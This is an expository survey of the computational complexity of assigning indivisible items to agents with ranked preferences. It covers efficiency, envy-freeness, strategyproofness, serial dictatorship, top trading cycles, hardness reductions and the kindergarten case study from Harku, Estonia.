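# The assignment problem with ranked preferences: how hard it is to match agents to items fairly and efficiently

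## The problem, the goals and the measures of difficulty

The assignment problem is how to give indivisible items to people, called agents, who have different preferences over the items and cannot pay each other. Each agent gets one item, or several in some versions. A university faces this problem every year when it places students in dormitory rooms. Economists also call it house allocation, or one-sided matching, since only the agents have preferences. Economists and social choice theorists study which assignments are fair or efficient, and computer scientists study how much computation it takes to find them. Many desirable assignments are very hard to compute, even though they are easy to describe.

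### Agents, items and rankings

An instance of the problem consists of n agents, m items, and one ranking of the items for each agent. An assignment gives each agent at most one item and each item to at most one agent. Much of the theory assumes n = m, so that every agent receives exactly one item.

A ranking is strict if the agent is never indifferent between two items; otherwise it has ties. It is complete if it covers every item. *Fair Societies* (2025) also allows incomplete rankings, in which an agent ranks only some of the items. These distinctions affect the results. For example, an agent taking its best remaining item has only one choice if its ranking is strict, but with ties it may pick, from two items it likes equally, the one that another agent badly wants.

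The running example has agents A, B and C, items a, b and c, and strict, complete rankings:

- A: a > b > c
- B: b > a > c
- C: a > c > b

A ranking shows the order of an agent's preferences but not their strength. Agent A may barely prefer a to b, or may detest everything but a, and still give the same ranking. *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) lists several good reasons to work with rankings alone. Agents have less to report, numerical values may be unavailable, and where money is ruled out, a rule that uses numerical values may give agents more room to manipulate it.

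In operations research, "the assignment problem" usually refers to a different problem, in which the input is a known number for each pair of agent and item and the task is to find the assignment with the largest sum. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme*, count that problem among the most studied in the field, with several very efficient algorithms. Those algorithms don't solve the ranked problem, because rankings supply no numbers to add up. Even with numbers, an assignment with a large total can leave one agent very badly off. Someone also has to decide how one person's 80 compares with another's, and people may exaggerate the numbers they report.

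### Where the problem came from

*Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2011) traces the field to a 1974 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf. In their market, each agent already owns one item, such as a house, and may trade it for another. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) introduced the version in which nobody owns the items and a central planner hands them out.

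Hylland and Zeckhauser considered how Harvard College placed its freshmen in residence halls for their later years. In 1975 and 1976 the college used a procedure based on the students' rankings, and relatively few students got their first choice. In 1977 it therefore gave priority to first choices. It put the students in a random order, filled the halls with students who had listed them first, and turned to second choices only after going through all the first choices. This gave a student whose true favourite was popular a reason to hide it. By listing a less popular second choice first, the student gave up a small chance of the favourite for a much better chance of the second choice. Harvard's administrators believed that many students did this.

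The same problem arises whenever a planner distributes indivisible items without prices. Sönmez and Ünver mention organs from deceased donors, offices and parking spaces. Hylland and Zeckhauser mention seats on legislative committees and household chores. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues add school seats, time slots in schedules and the joint assets of a divorcing couple, where each agent receives more than one item.

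### What makes an assignment good

An assignment is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other assignment makes some agent better off and no agent worse off. Suppose that in the running example A holds b, B holds a and C holds c. A prefers a and B prefers b, so both gain by swapping, which means the assignment is not efficient. Such a swap is the smallest case of a trading cycle, a ring of agents who each strictly prefer the next agent's item to their own. When rankings are strict and every item has a holder, an assignment is Pareto optimal exactly when it contains no trading cycle. Aziz, de Haan and Rastegari (2016) describe this fact as folklore in *Pareto Optimal Allocation under Uncertain Preferences*.

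Efficiency alone is a weak requirement. Serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a fixed order and each takes their favorite remaining item, is always efficient under strict rankings, however badly the last agent fares. Hylland and Zeckhauser set it aside because they thought people would not generally regard it as equitable.

Envy-freeness, the most common standard of fairness, requires that no agent prefer what another agent received to what it received itself. Proportionality requires that each of n agents receive at least 1/n of the value it places on all the items together. Kamiyama, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation*, point out that envy-freeness in the one-item problem depends only on rankings, while proportionality depends on numerical values. In calculating the total value, they count only the items that agents receive. When every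 item is allocated and values are additive, envy-freeness implies proportionality, because an agent without envy values its own part at least as highly as each of the n parts, so its own part is worth at least 1/n of the total to it.

Strategyproofness is a property of mechanisms, the rules that turn reported rankings into assignments. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other agents report. Serial dictatorship is strategyproof because an agent's report matters only when its turn comes, and reporting truthfully then gets it the best item still available. Harvard's 1977 procedure is not strategyproof. Strategyproofness matters, according to Sönmez and Ünver, because a manipulable mechanism rewards sophisticated participants at the expense of the others and forces everyone to guess what the others will report.

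### Why fairness without chance usually fails

When there are equal numbers of agents and items and every item must be given out, an envy-free assignment exists if and only if all the agents can receive one of their favourites at once. In such an assignment, no agent prefers another's item to its own. In any other assignment, some agent misses out on its favourites and envies whoever holds one.

We can test that condition by drawing a line from each agent to each of its top-ranked items and looking for a perfect matching, a set of lines that uses every agent and every item exactly once. *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) notes that standard algorithms do this quickly. But such a matching rarely exists. If each agent's ranking is strict and drawn at random, the chance that all n favourites differ is n!/nⁿ, which is 2/9 for three agents and about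 1 in 2,756 for ten. In the running example, A and C both rank a first, so every way of handing out all three items leaves some agent envious.

The literature has three ways out: lotteries, spare items, and several items per agent.

A lottery lets agents share an item by giving each of them a chance of receiving it. For example, two agents who want the same room can toss a coin. The table of each agent's chance of receiving each item is called the probability matrix of the lottery. In *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, Budish, Che and colleagues work with this table instead of the full list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, an approach they credit to Hylland and Zeckhauser. When there are n agents and n items, the table loses nothing essential because of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which says that any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to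 one is the probability matrix of some lottery over complete assignments. Fairness alone is then easy to achieve, because nobody has grounds for envy if every agent has a 1/n chance of every item. But this lottery ignores the agents' rankings and may be very inefficient.

When there are more items than agents, the planner can withhold items that cause envy. Gan and colleagues give an example with two agents and three items, where one agent ranks the items 1 > 2 > 3 and the other 1 > 3 > 2. If the planner withholds item 1, which both want most, and gives item 2 to the first agent and item 3 to the second, neither envies the other. This assignment is inefficient, because either agent could have had item 1 without making the other worse off.

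When agents receive several items each, the other items can make up for missing a favourite. Suppose one agent ranks four items w > x > y > z and another ranks them x > w > z > y. If the first receives w and y and the second receives x and z, each prefers its own pair, whatever numerical values underlie the rankings, because the first prefers w to x and y to z, while the second prefers x to w and z to y. Most pairs of bundles, and most pairs of lotteries, cannot be compared this way from the rankings alone.

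### Comparing shares by stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance (SD) is the standard way to compare lotteries or bundles when only rankings are available. One share is at least as good as another for an agent if, for every k, it contains at least as much of the agent's top k items. For a strict ranking o₁ > o₂ > … > oₘ, a share p is at least as good as a share q when

p(o₁) + … + p(oₖ) ≥ q(o₁) + … + q(oₖ) for every k from 1 to m.

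In a lottery, p(o) is the probability of receiving item o, while in a bundle it is 1 if the bundle contains o and 0 if not. If there are ties, the sums run over whole groups of equally good items.

Consider an agent with the ranking a > b > c and three possible lotteries:

| Lottery | a | b | c | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
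| R | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

P dominates Q because its running totals are at least as large in every column. P and R are incomparable because P has more of the top item, while R has more of the top two together. Which of them the agent prefers depends on how strongly it prefers some items to others. If a, b and c are worth 100, 10 and 0 to the agent, P has an expected value of 53 and R has 37. If they are worth 100, 80 and 0, P has 74 and R has 86. No values that fit the ranking can put Q ahead of P. In general, one share dominates another exactly when it is worth at least as much under all such values.

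The goals can be extended to shares by comparing them with stochastic dominance (SD). A probability matrix is SD envy-free if each agent's share is at least as good, in this sense, as every other agent's share. It is SD proportional if each share is at least as good as the equal share, 1/n of every item. A lottery mechanism is strategyproof in this sense if reporting truthfully gives an agent a share at least as good as any lie would.

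There are two kinds of efficiency. A lottery is ex post efficient if it can be written as a mixture of Pareto optimal assignments, so that no mutually beneficial trade remains after the draw. A probability matrix is ordinally efficient if no other matrix is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one, as judged by stochastic dominance. Ordinal efficiency is stronger, because agents may be able to gain by trading probabilities before the draw even when no beneficial trade would remain after it.

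These standards are strict, and meeting them may be impossible even with several items per agent. In the four-item example, suppose the second agent's ranking is instead x > y > w > z, as in an example that Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues use. SD proportionality requires each agent to get at least half of its top item, which means all of it, and at least one and a half of its top three, which means two. Both agents have w, x and y as their top three, so together they would need four items from a set of three, and no assignment is SD proportional.

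### Measuring how hard a question is

Computer scientists classify problems by how the required work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. When each agent gets one item, the question "Is this assignment Pareto optimal?" belongs to P. An algorithm can draw an arrow from each agent to everyone who holds an item it prefers to its own, then search for a ring of arrows, whose agents could all do better by trading. A computer can do this quickly even for thousands of agents.

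Another question is whether some Pareto optimal assignment gives agent i the item o. If the answer is yes, the assignment itself is a short proof, which can be checked with the arrows. Questions whose yes answers have short, easily checked proofs form the class NP. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking it, since 20 agents and 20 items allow more than 2 × 10¹⁸ assignments. In the 2016 paper on uncertain preferences, Aziz and colleagues note that this question is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP, so P would equal NP. Almost all researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so every hardness result of this kind is conditional on P ≠ NP.

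The opposite question is whether agent i fails to get item o in every Pareto optimal assignment. A "no" answer has a short proof, but proving a "yes" seems to require checking every assignment. Questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked proofs form the class coNP, and this one is coNP-complete.

Random serial dictatorship (RSD) puts the agents in a random order and lets them choose items in turn. Running it once is easy, but calculating an agent's exact chance of receiving a given item requires knowing how many of the n! possible orders give the agent that item. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* that this calculation is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one, because counting solutions also shows whether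 any exist.

For some problems a solution always exists, and the difficulty lies in finding it. PPAD is a class of such search problems, and its hardest members are as hard as computing equilibria and fixed points that are guaranteed to exist. One example is the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, in which agents spend equal amounts of artificial money on probabilities of receiving items, and the task is to find prices at which demand matches supply. Chen and colleagues proved that finding approximate equilibrium prices and shares is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the market grows. Exact solutions can involve irrational numbers. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* that finding them is complete for FIXP, a class of exact fixed-point problems that contains PPAD.

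The last class, Σ₂ᵖ, appears when agents receive several items and value them numerically. Deciding whether some assignment is both envy-free and Pareto optimal is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as any question of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a quick test passes?" Here x is an assignment, y is any alternative assignment, and the test checks that x is envy-free and that y does not improve on it. When each agent receives one item, a search for trading cycles replaces the check against every y. No such shortcut is available for bundles, so even someone given the right assignment has no quick way to show that it is efficient.

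### What a reduction proves

Nearly all these hardness results rest on reductions. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates every instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too, so the new problem is at least as hard. Translating the new problem into the hard one would not show that the new problem is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

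Kamiyama and colleagues show that, with numerical values and one item per agent, deciding whether a proportional assignment exists is NP-complete. They reduce from exact 3-set cover, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether N/3 of M given three-element subsets can cover all N elements. The reduction creates one agent for each element and three items for each subset. It also adds T extra agents and T extra items, where T is large, and the extra agents want only the extra items. An element's agent values the three items of the jth subset at 8T, 6T − j and 5T + j if the subset contains the element, and at 0 otherwise. It values each extra item at 8T + 8N − 19.

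The value 8T + 8N − 19 makes the proportional share of each element's agent exactly 8T when a cover exists. If there is a cover, give each element's agent the item worth 8T to it from the subset that covers it, and give the extra agents the extra items. An element's agent then values the assigned items in its own subset at 19T and those among the extra items at T(8T + 8N − 19), for a total of 8T(T + N). Dividing this total by the T + N agents gives a share of 8T, which is the value of the item the agent has. Conversely, an agent without an item worth 8T to it falls short of its share, and Kamiyama and colleagues show that all the agents can reach their shares together only if a cover exists. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a proportional assignment exists would therefore also decide quickly whether a cover exists.

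A reduction of this kind concerns the worst case. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every instance correctly (unless P = NP), and the instances used in the proof may, like the one above, have values that would never occur in dormitory assignment. Many other instances are easy. For example, some Pareto optimal assignment gives agent i the item o whenever o is i's favourite, because i can choose first. The same is true when all the agents share one strict ranking and every item goes to someone, because every assignment is then Pareto optimal. Some hard problems also become manageable when one quantity stays small. If an algorithm takes time that is exponential in the number of agents but polynomial in everything else, the problem is called fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of agents. Such an algorithm can be practical for five agents and five hundred items,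 but not for five hundred agents.

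## Finding an efficient assignment, and finding a particular one

Serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns to choose, is often used in practice. Cechlárová, Fleiner and Schlotter (2017), in *Possible and necessary allocations under serial dictatorship with incomplete preference lists*, give the example of the United States Military Academy, which ranks cadets by academic, physical and military performance and lets them choose their specialties in that order. American sports leagues hold their drafts in much the same way, with the previous season's worst team choosing first. A computer can run the procedure in one pass through the rankings, so finding some efficient assignment is easy. Finding one that also meets another of the planner's goals, such as giving a particular child a place at a particular school, is often much harder.

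### Every efficient assignment comes from some order of choosing

Suppose that rankings are strict but may be incomplete, and that an agent prefers any item on its list to getting nothing. An assignment is then Pareto optimal exactly when it has no trading cycle and no agent prefers an unassigned item to what that agent has.

If an agent prefers an unassigned item or there is a trading cycle, the assignment is not Pareto optimal, because the agent could take the item or the agents in the cycle could trade. Conversely, if an assignment M is not Pareto optimal, some other assignment N makes at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. Consider the item that one of these better-off agents gets in N. If nobody holds it in M, it is an unassigned item that the agent prefers. Otherwise, a second agent holds it in M and gets a different item in N. The second agent is no worse off in N and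 its ranking is strict, so it must also be better off, and we can repeat the step with its item in N. Since there are finitely many agents, the chain eventually reaches an item that nobody holds in M or returns to an agent it has already visited. In the second case, the agents between the two visits form a trading cycle.

The Pareto optimal assignments are also exactly the ones that serial dictatorship can produce. To see that every order of choosing gives an efficient result, suppose another assignment were better for someone and worse for nobody. Consider the first agent in the order whose item differs between the two. Everyone before it has the same item in both, so its item in the other assignment was still available at its turn. It chose an item it prefers, so the other assignment makes it worse off.

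Conversely, we can recover an order from any Pareto optimal assignment. At least one agent must hold its favourite item. If none did, each agent could point to the holder of its favourite, since an item that someone prefers to their own cannot be unassigned. Following these arrows would eventually lead to a cycle of agents who would all gain by trading. We put an agent who holds its favourite first in the order, remove it along with its item, and repeat with those who remain. An agent with nothing can come next in the order as soon as every item on its list has been removed. *Counting Houses of Pareto Optimal Matchings in the House Allocation Problem* (Asinowski, Keszegh and Miltzow, 2014) gives a proof along these lines and mentions several earlier ones.

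In the running example, A ranks a > b > c, B ranks b > a > c and C ranks a > c > b. The six possible orders produce three different assignments:

| Order of choosing | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or A, C, B or B, A, C | a | b | c |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | c | b | a |
| C, A, B | b | c | a |

These are the only Pareto optimal assignments. Each of the other three contains a trading cycle. If A has b, B has a and C has c, A and B would both gain by swapping. B and C would both gain by swapping if A has a, B has c and C has b, or if A has c, B has a and C has b.

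With ties, serial dictatorship can be inefficient, because an agent may break a tie in a way that needlessly hurts someone later in the order. In *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem*, Krysta, Manlove and colleagues (2014) propose promising each agent an item from a group the agent likes equally, without yet fixing which one. On each later agent's turn, the algorithm finds the best group on that agent's list that can still provide an item, moving earlier agents to other items in their own groups if necessary. This version is strategyproof and always efficient, and it can produce every Pareto optimal assignment. It runs in polynomial time, though more slowly than a single pass through the lists.

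### When the agents already own items

Serial dictatorship doesn't suit tenants who want to exchange homes, because a tenant late in the order could end up with a worse home than the one they brought. Top trading cycles, a procedure from Shapley and Scarf's 1974 paper on housing markets, avoids this. Each agent points to the owner of its favourite item, who may be the agent itself. Everyone points to someone, so the arrows must contain at least one ring. Each agent in a ring takes its favourite item and leaves. The remaining agents then point to the owners of their favourites among the remaining items, and the procedure continues until everyone has left.

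Suppose that in the running example A owns c, B owns a and C owns b. A and C both want a, so they point to B, while B wants b and points to C. B and C form a ring, so B gets b and C gets a. A is alone and keeps c. Another efficient assignment gives a to A, b to B and c to C, which all three prefer to what they own. But B and C have reason to reject it, because if they trade only with each other, B does just as well and C does better.

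Top trading cycles produces an efficient assignment for the same reason as serial dictatorship. The agents who leave first get their favourite items, those who leave next get their favourites among what remains, and so on. No owner ends up worse off, since an agent can always keep its own item by pointing to itself. An agent i also can't gain by lying. Any item that leaves before i does leaves in a ring that i is not part of, and that ring forms whatever i reports. Among the items still there when i leaves, i already gets its favourite.

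When agents may rank the items in any strict order, top trading cycles is the only procedure that is efficient, strategyproof and acceptable to every owner. *An Optimal Procedure to Check Pareto-Optimality in House Markets with Single-Peaked Preferences* cites this result and notes that a second procedure, the Crawler, has the same three properties when the items lie along a line and each agent likes an item less the further it lies from the agent's favourite in either direction.

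Some school systems have used a version of top trading cycles in which no student starts out owning a seat, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Biró and Gudmundsson (2020) note in *Complexity of finding Pareto-efficient allocations of highest welfare* that this version is the same as serial dictatorship when all schools have the same priority order.

### How many agents receive an item

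When lists are incomplete, efficient assignments can differ in size. Suppose agent 1 ranks a > b and agent 2 accepts only a. If agent 1 chooses first, it takes a and agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 2 chooses first, it takes a and agent 1 gets b, so both have an item. Both assignments are Pareto optimal, since the agent without a can gain only by taking it from the other.

A planner who wants to serve as many agents as possible can find a largest efficient assignment quickly. The planner first finds a largest assignment with a standard matching algorithm, which ignores the order of each agent's list. Agents then exchange their items for unassigned ones they prefer until no such exchange is left, and finally trade with one another by top trading cycles. In both steps, agents give up an item only for one they prefer, so the number of agents served stays the same. An algorithm by Abraham, Cechlárová,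 Manlove and Mehlhorn, which Krysta and colleagues cite, needs on the order of √n·L steps for strict rankings, where n is the number of agents and L is the total length of their lists. For 10,000 agents who each list ten items, √n·L is ten million, which is little work for a computer. With ties, the fastest method that Krysta and colleagues knew of takes somewhat longer.

A planner might want to know the size of a smallest efficient assignment to see how badly an unlucky order of choosing could turn out. Finding such an assignment is NP-hard, even if every agent lists at most two items, as Cechlárová, Eirinakis and colleagues (2013) proved in *Pareto optimality in many-to-many matching problems*. They also showed that finding a largest efficient assignment becomes NP-complete once agents can take several items each, for example when students sign up for several courses within a budget.

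Serial dictatorship, in any order, still serves at least half as many agents as the largest assignment does. If the largest assignment pairs an agent with an item, then in any efficient assignment either that agent has an item or someone else has taken that item, since otherwise the agent could take it. So each pair in the largest assignment shares an agent or an item with some pair in the efficient one. Each pair in the efficient assignment can share its agent with at most one pair in the largest assignment and its item with at most one, so the efficient assignment has at least half as many pairs. It follows that any two efficient assignments differ in size by at most a factor of two, and that any order of choosing gives an assignment at most twice as large as the smallest efficient one.

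Agents can manipulate the algorithm for the largest efficient assignment. Krysta and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than half the maximum size. Suppose two agents both list item a first and item b second. A mechanism that always served more than half the maximum number would have to serve both, so one of them, say agent 1, would get b. Now suppose agent 1 reports that only a is acceptable. If the mechanism gives it a, agent 1 has gained by lying. If not, the mechanism serves at most one agent, although it could serve two under the reported lists. Serial dictatorship does guarantee half the maximum, so the bound is tight.

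The guarantee improves if the agents choose in random order. The expected number served is then at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63 percent. Krysta and colleagues also prove that no lottery over strategyproof mechanisms that always produces an efficient assignment can guarantee more than 13/18 of the maximum, or about 72 percent. Their proofs do not rule out a mechanism with a guarantee between 63 and 72 percent. But they show that 63 percent is the best possible guarantee for mechanisms that assign the agents' roles at random and in which no agent can change what others receive without changing what it receives itself.

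### Giving a particular agent a particular item

Deciding whether some efficient assignment gives agent i the item o is NP-complete. By the equivalence with serial dictatorship, this means asking whether i gets o under some order of choosing. Saban and Sethuraman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Computing the Random Priority Allocation Matrix* that the question is hard even when there are as many items as agents and every agent ranks them all.

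Cechlárová and colleagues give a short proof for incomplete lists. They reduce from vertex cover, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some k vertices of a graph together touch every edge. Suppose the graph has p vertices and q edges. The reduction creates one item for each vertex, one item for each edge, p + q − k special items and the item o. The agents and their lists are as follows:

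| Agents | List, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| One for each vertex v | All the special items, then v's item |
| Two for each edge, one for each endpoint v | All the special items, then v's item, then the edge's item |
| Agent i | All the edge items, then o |

Agent i gets o only if other agents have taken all q edge items before its turn. In any such order, the q agents who took edge items did so because all the special items and the items of their own vertices were already taken. That leaves p + q other vertex and edge agents, and p + q − k of them took special items, so at most k agents can have taken vertex items. Every edge has an endpoint whose item was taken, so the vertices whose items were taken form a cover with at most k vertices.

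The reverse direction can be seen in a graph with three vertices u, v and w, and edges from u to v and from v to w. The vertex v touches both edges, so k = 1 is enough, and the reduction creates 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 special items. The vertex agents of u and w go first, along with the edge agents whose endpoints are u and w, and these four take the special items. The vertex agent of v then has to take v's item. The two remaining edge agents would also have liked v's item, but it is gone, so they take the two edge items, and agent i is left with o. The same kind of order works for any graph with a cover of k vertices, so finding a suitable order is as hard as finding a small cover.

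The lists in this proof are long, but Cechlárová and colleagues show how to replace an agent with a long list with a chain of agents with short ones, so the question is hard even when no agent lists more than three items. When each agent lists at most two, they can answer it in linear time. They draw each item as a point and each agent as an arrow from its first choice to its second. An agent can end up with its second choice exactly when its arrow ends a path that starts at an item two or more agents rank first. One of those agents takes that item, which pushes the first agent on the path to its second choice. That second choice is the next agent's favourite, so the next agent is pushed to its own second choice, and so on along the path.

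Saban and Sethuraman found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether agent i gets o under every order, when there are as many items as agents and all the lists are complete. They expected the result to hold without those conditions. But Cechlárová and colleagues proved that the question is coNP-complete with incomplete lists, by taking the reduction above and adding an agent who accepts only o. The new agent gets o under every order exactly when agent i never does, so a polynomial-time test would again determine whether a small cover exists.

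There is a similar contrast when the planner cares only about whether anyone gets item x. Suppose there are more items than agents and every agent ranks them all. If an efficient assignment leaves x unused, every agent must hold something it prefers to x, because otherwise some agent would take x. Conversely, if any assignment gives every agent something better than x, the agents can trade until the assignment is efficient, and nobody ends up with x because they only move up their lists. A standard matching algorithm can therefore quickly determine whether an efficient assignment can leave x unused. But deciding whether an efficient assignment can use x is NP-complete, and Asinowski and colleagues proved that it remains so when agents list only three items each. They also showed that, across all their efficient assignments, n agents can use at most n + n/2 + n/3 + … + n/n different items,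 with each term rounded down. For ten agents the limit is 27, even if they are choosing from thousands of items.

### The efficient assignment with the highest welfare score

A planner may want the efficient assignment with the highest total score, rather than one that includes a particular pair. Each pair of agent and item has a score, which might reflect how short a child's journey to school is, or how likely a refugee is to find work in a given town. Biró and Gudmundsson describe a court case from Lund in Sweden, where a popular school had given its places to the students who lived closest. One student lived 2.2 kilometres from it and had to attend another school, 3.2 kilometres from home. A second student got in, but the other school was only 250 metres further from that student's home. Two courts sided with the first student's parents. Both students wanted the same school, so swapping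 them would not make the assignment inefficient, and it would shorten their combined walk by 750 metres.

If efficiency doesn't matter, finding the highest total is the classical assignment problem from operations research, which the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, solves quickly. Requiring the assignment to be efficient makes the problem NP-hard. Suppose one pair, agent i and item o, has a score of 1 and every other pair has a score of 0. The highest total among efficient assignments is then 1 if some order of choosing gives o to i, and 0 if none does, so computing it answers Saban and Sethuraman's question. Approximating the highest total is also NP-hard, because an algorithm that always achieved even one percent of it would have to find an efficient assignment with a positive score whenever one existed, which would answer the same question.

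Some kinds of score are much easier to handle. If a planner's scores always rise as an agent gets something it likes better, any assignment with the highest total is efficient, since an improvement for the agents would raise the total. The Hungarian method is then enough to find one. It also works when the score depends only on the agent, as when a university wants to admit the students with the best grades and doesn't mind which programme they join. In that case, Biró and Gudmundsson add a bonus for each step up an agent's list, too small to change which agents the planner favours, so that the scores rise with the agents' preferences.

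Finding an efficient assignment with the highest total score is harder when scores depend only on the item, provided there are more items than agents. The proof is a reduction from the problem of finding the smallest efficient assignment. Given an instance of that problem with n agents, the reduction adds n spare items that score 1 each and gives the original items a score of 0. Every agent ranks the spare items just below the original items it accepts. An efficient assignment with the highest total score then gives spare items to as many agents as possible, and therefore gives original items to as few as possible.

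For the general problem, Biró and Gudmundsson wrote an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole-number variables that standard software can solve, though it may take exponential time in the worst case. The hard part was expressing efficiency as linear conditions, which they did by giving each item a price. When rankings are strict, unassigned items must have a price of 0, and any item that an agent prefers to its own must have a higher price than its own. This rules out trading cycles, because the price would have to rise at every step around the cycle and still end where it started. A further condition ensures that no agent without an item could take an unassigned one. In the running example, if A has c, B has b and C has a, the prices can be 0 for c and 1 for both a and b. If A has b and B has a, no prices work, because a would need a higher price than b, and b a higher price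 than a.

Biró and Gudmundsson tested the program on the 2016 allocation of kindergarten places in Harku, Estonia, where 152 children needed places and seven kindergartens had 155 in total. Pairing a child with a closer kindergarten gave a higher score. The program had more than 1,000 variables and constraints, and the software solved it within seconds. The table compares the solution with top trading cycles, where the closest children had priority, and with the assignment that has the highest score regardless of efficiency.

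| Method | Children with their first choice | Average rank of the child's kindergarten | Average distance in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles | 102 | 1.85 | 3,789 |
| Highest score among efficient assignments | 106 | 1.74 | 3,171 |
| Highest score overall | 80 | 2.16 | 3,024 |

Requiring efficiency added about 150 metres to the average journey, and 26 more children got their first choice. The program's solution was better than that of top trading cycles on all three measures.

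Harku may have been an unusually easy case. Families there preferred the closer kindergarten in roughly 81 percent of comparisons, which is close to the case where scores rise with the agents' own preferences and the Hungarian method would be enough. But Biró and Gudmundsson also used free software to solve simulated instances with 1,000 students and ten schools of 100 places each. They ran 100 instances for each of three kinds of preferences, in which students cared mostly about distance, mostly about school quality, or equally about distance, quality and a random factor. The average distance was between 15 and 24 percent shorter than under top trading cycles. With only ten different schools, these instances are still far from those the hardness proofs rely on, where nearly every item is different.

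However, families can manipulate the program. One kindergarten in Harku was unpopular and never filled its places, so an efficient assignment could not send a child to any kindergarten the family had ranked below it. A family that lived close to its favourite and far from the unpopular kindergarten could rank the unpopular one second. The program would then have to assign the child to one of these two, and would often assign the nearby favourite. Most of the 46 families who missed their first choice could have got it this way if nobody else had changed their list. For some of the others, the trick would have sent the child to the unpopular kindergarten.

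### Moving as few owners as possible

When agents already own items, reassigning those items can be expensive. A housing authority that lets tenants exchange homes, for example, has to pay for removals, and the moves disrupt the tenants' lives. Salman (2025), in *Complexity of the Object Allocation Problem with Minimum Number of Changes*, therefore seeks an assignment that is efficient, leaves no owner worse off and moves as few agents as possible. Top trading cycles finds an efficient assignment that leaves no owner worse off, but it may move more agents than necessary.

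Salman proves that deciding whether such an assignment can move at most K agents is NP-complete, again by a reduction from vertex cover. Each vertex v of the graph becomes three agents, who own the items Av, Bv and Cv. They rank the items as follows, leaving out anything worse than what they own:

| Owner of | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Av | Bv, then the A items of all neighbouring vertices, then Av |
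| Bv | Cv, then Av, then Bv |
| Cv | Bv, then Av, then Cv |

The owners of Bv and Cv must both move in any efficient assignment that is acceptable to everyone, since they would otherwise gain by swapping. The owner of Av may move or stay. If the A owners at two neighbouring vertices both stayed, they would want to swap, and the assignment would not be efficient. So the vertices where all three agents move must include at least one end of every edge, which makes them a vertex cover. A graph with N vertices has a cover of k vertices exactly when 2N + k moves are enough to reach such an assignment.

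The smallest graph with an edge shows how top trading cycles can move more agents than necessary. It has two vertices, which give six agents. Under top trading cycles, the owners of the B and C items swap at each vertex, and then the two A owners swap with each other, so all six agents move. An efficient assignment needs only five moves. At the first vertex, the A owner takes B, the B owner takes C and the C owner takes A. At the second vertex, the B and C owners swap and the A owner stays. The second vertex's A owner would like the first vertex's A item, but its new holder would trade it only for the first vertex's B item, and the agent who now holds that item won't trade because it is their favourite.

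The problem remains NP-complete when each agent prefers at most one item to its own, but only if items can come in several identical copies, such as flats of the same type. If every item has a single copy, each agent wants the item of at most one other agent, so the rings of agents who could trade cannot overlap. An efficient assignment must carry out all of these trades, so there is only one that everyone accepts, and top trading cycles finds it. With several copies, an agent may have a choice of trading partners, and different choices can lead to different numbers of moves.

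Salman also gives an integer program, which rules out trading cycles by attaching a number to each agent instead of a price to each item. An agent who prefers another agent's item to its own must have a larger number than that agent, so a cycle is again impossible. The program has one such condition for every combination of two agents and two items. An instance with 152 agents and seven kinds of item, like the one in Harku, would need more than 1.1 million conditions, though many of them would have no effect. Salman recommends the program for small and moderately sized instances, reports no test on real or simulated data, and leaves a real application to future work. Biró and Gudmundsson's program can also solve the fewest-moves problem, which is a special case of theirs. The planner gives a large score to every item that an agent likes at least as much as its own, so that nobody ends up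 worse off, and a small extra score to the agent's own item, so that as many agents as possible stay where they are.

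## When each agent has several possible rankings

A planner may not know exactly how the agents rank the items, because asking everyone for a complete ranking takes time and some people have not made up their minds. An agent may also have several rankings at once. For example, a student may rank rooms one way by rent and another by distance to lectures. In either case, the planner wants a single assignment that is efficient under every set of rankings, or under as many as possible. Testing whether a given assignment is efficient under all of them is usually easy, but finding such an assignment can be NP-hard even with only two sets of rankings.

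### Two models of uncertain preferences

In their paper on uncertain preferences, Aziz and colleagues assume that there are as many items as agents and that all rankings are strict and complete. They model the uncertainty in two ways. In the lottery model, each agent has its own probability distribution over rankings, and the agents' rankings are independent. The joint probability model uses a single distribution over profiles, each of which contains one ranking per agent.

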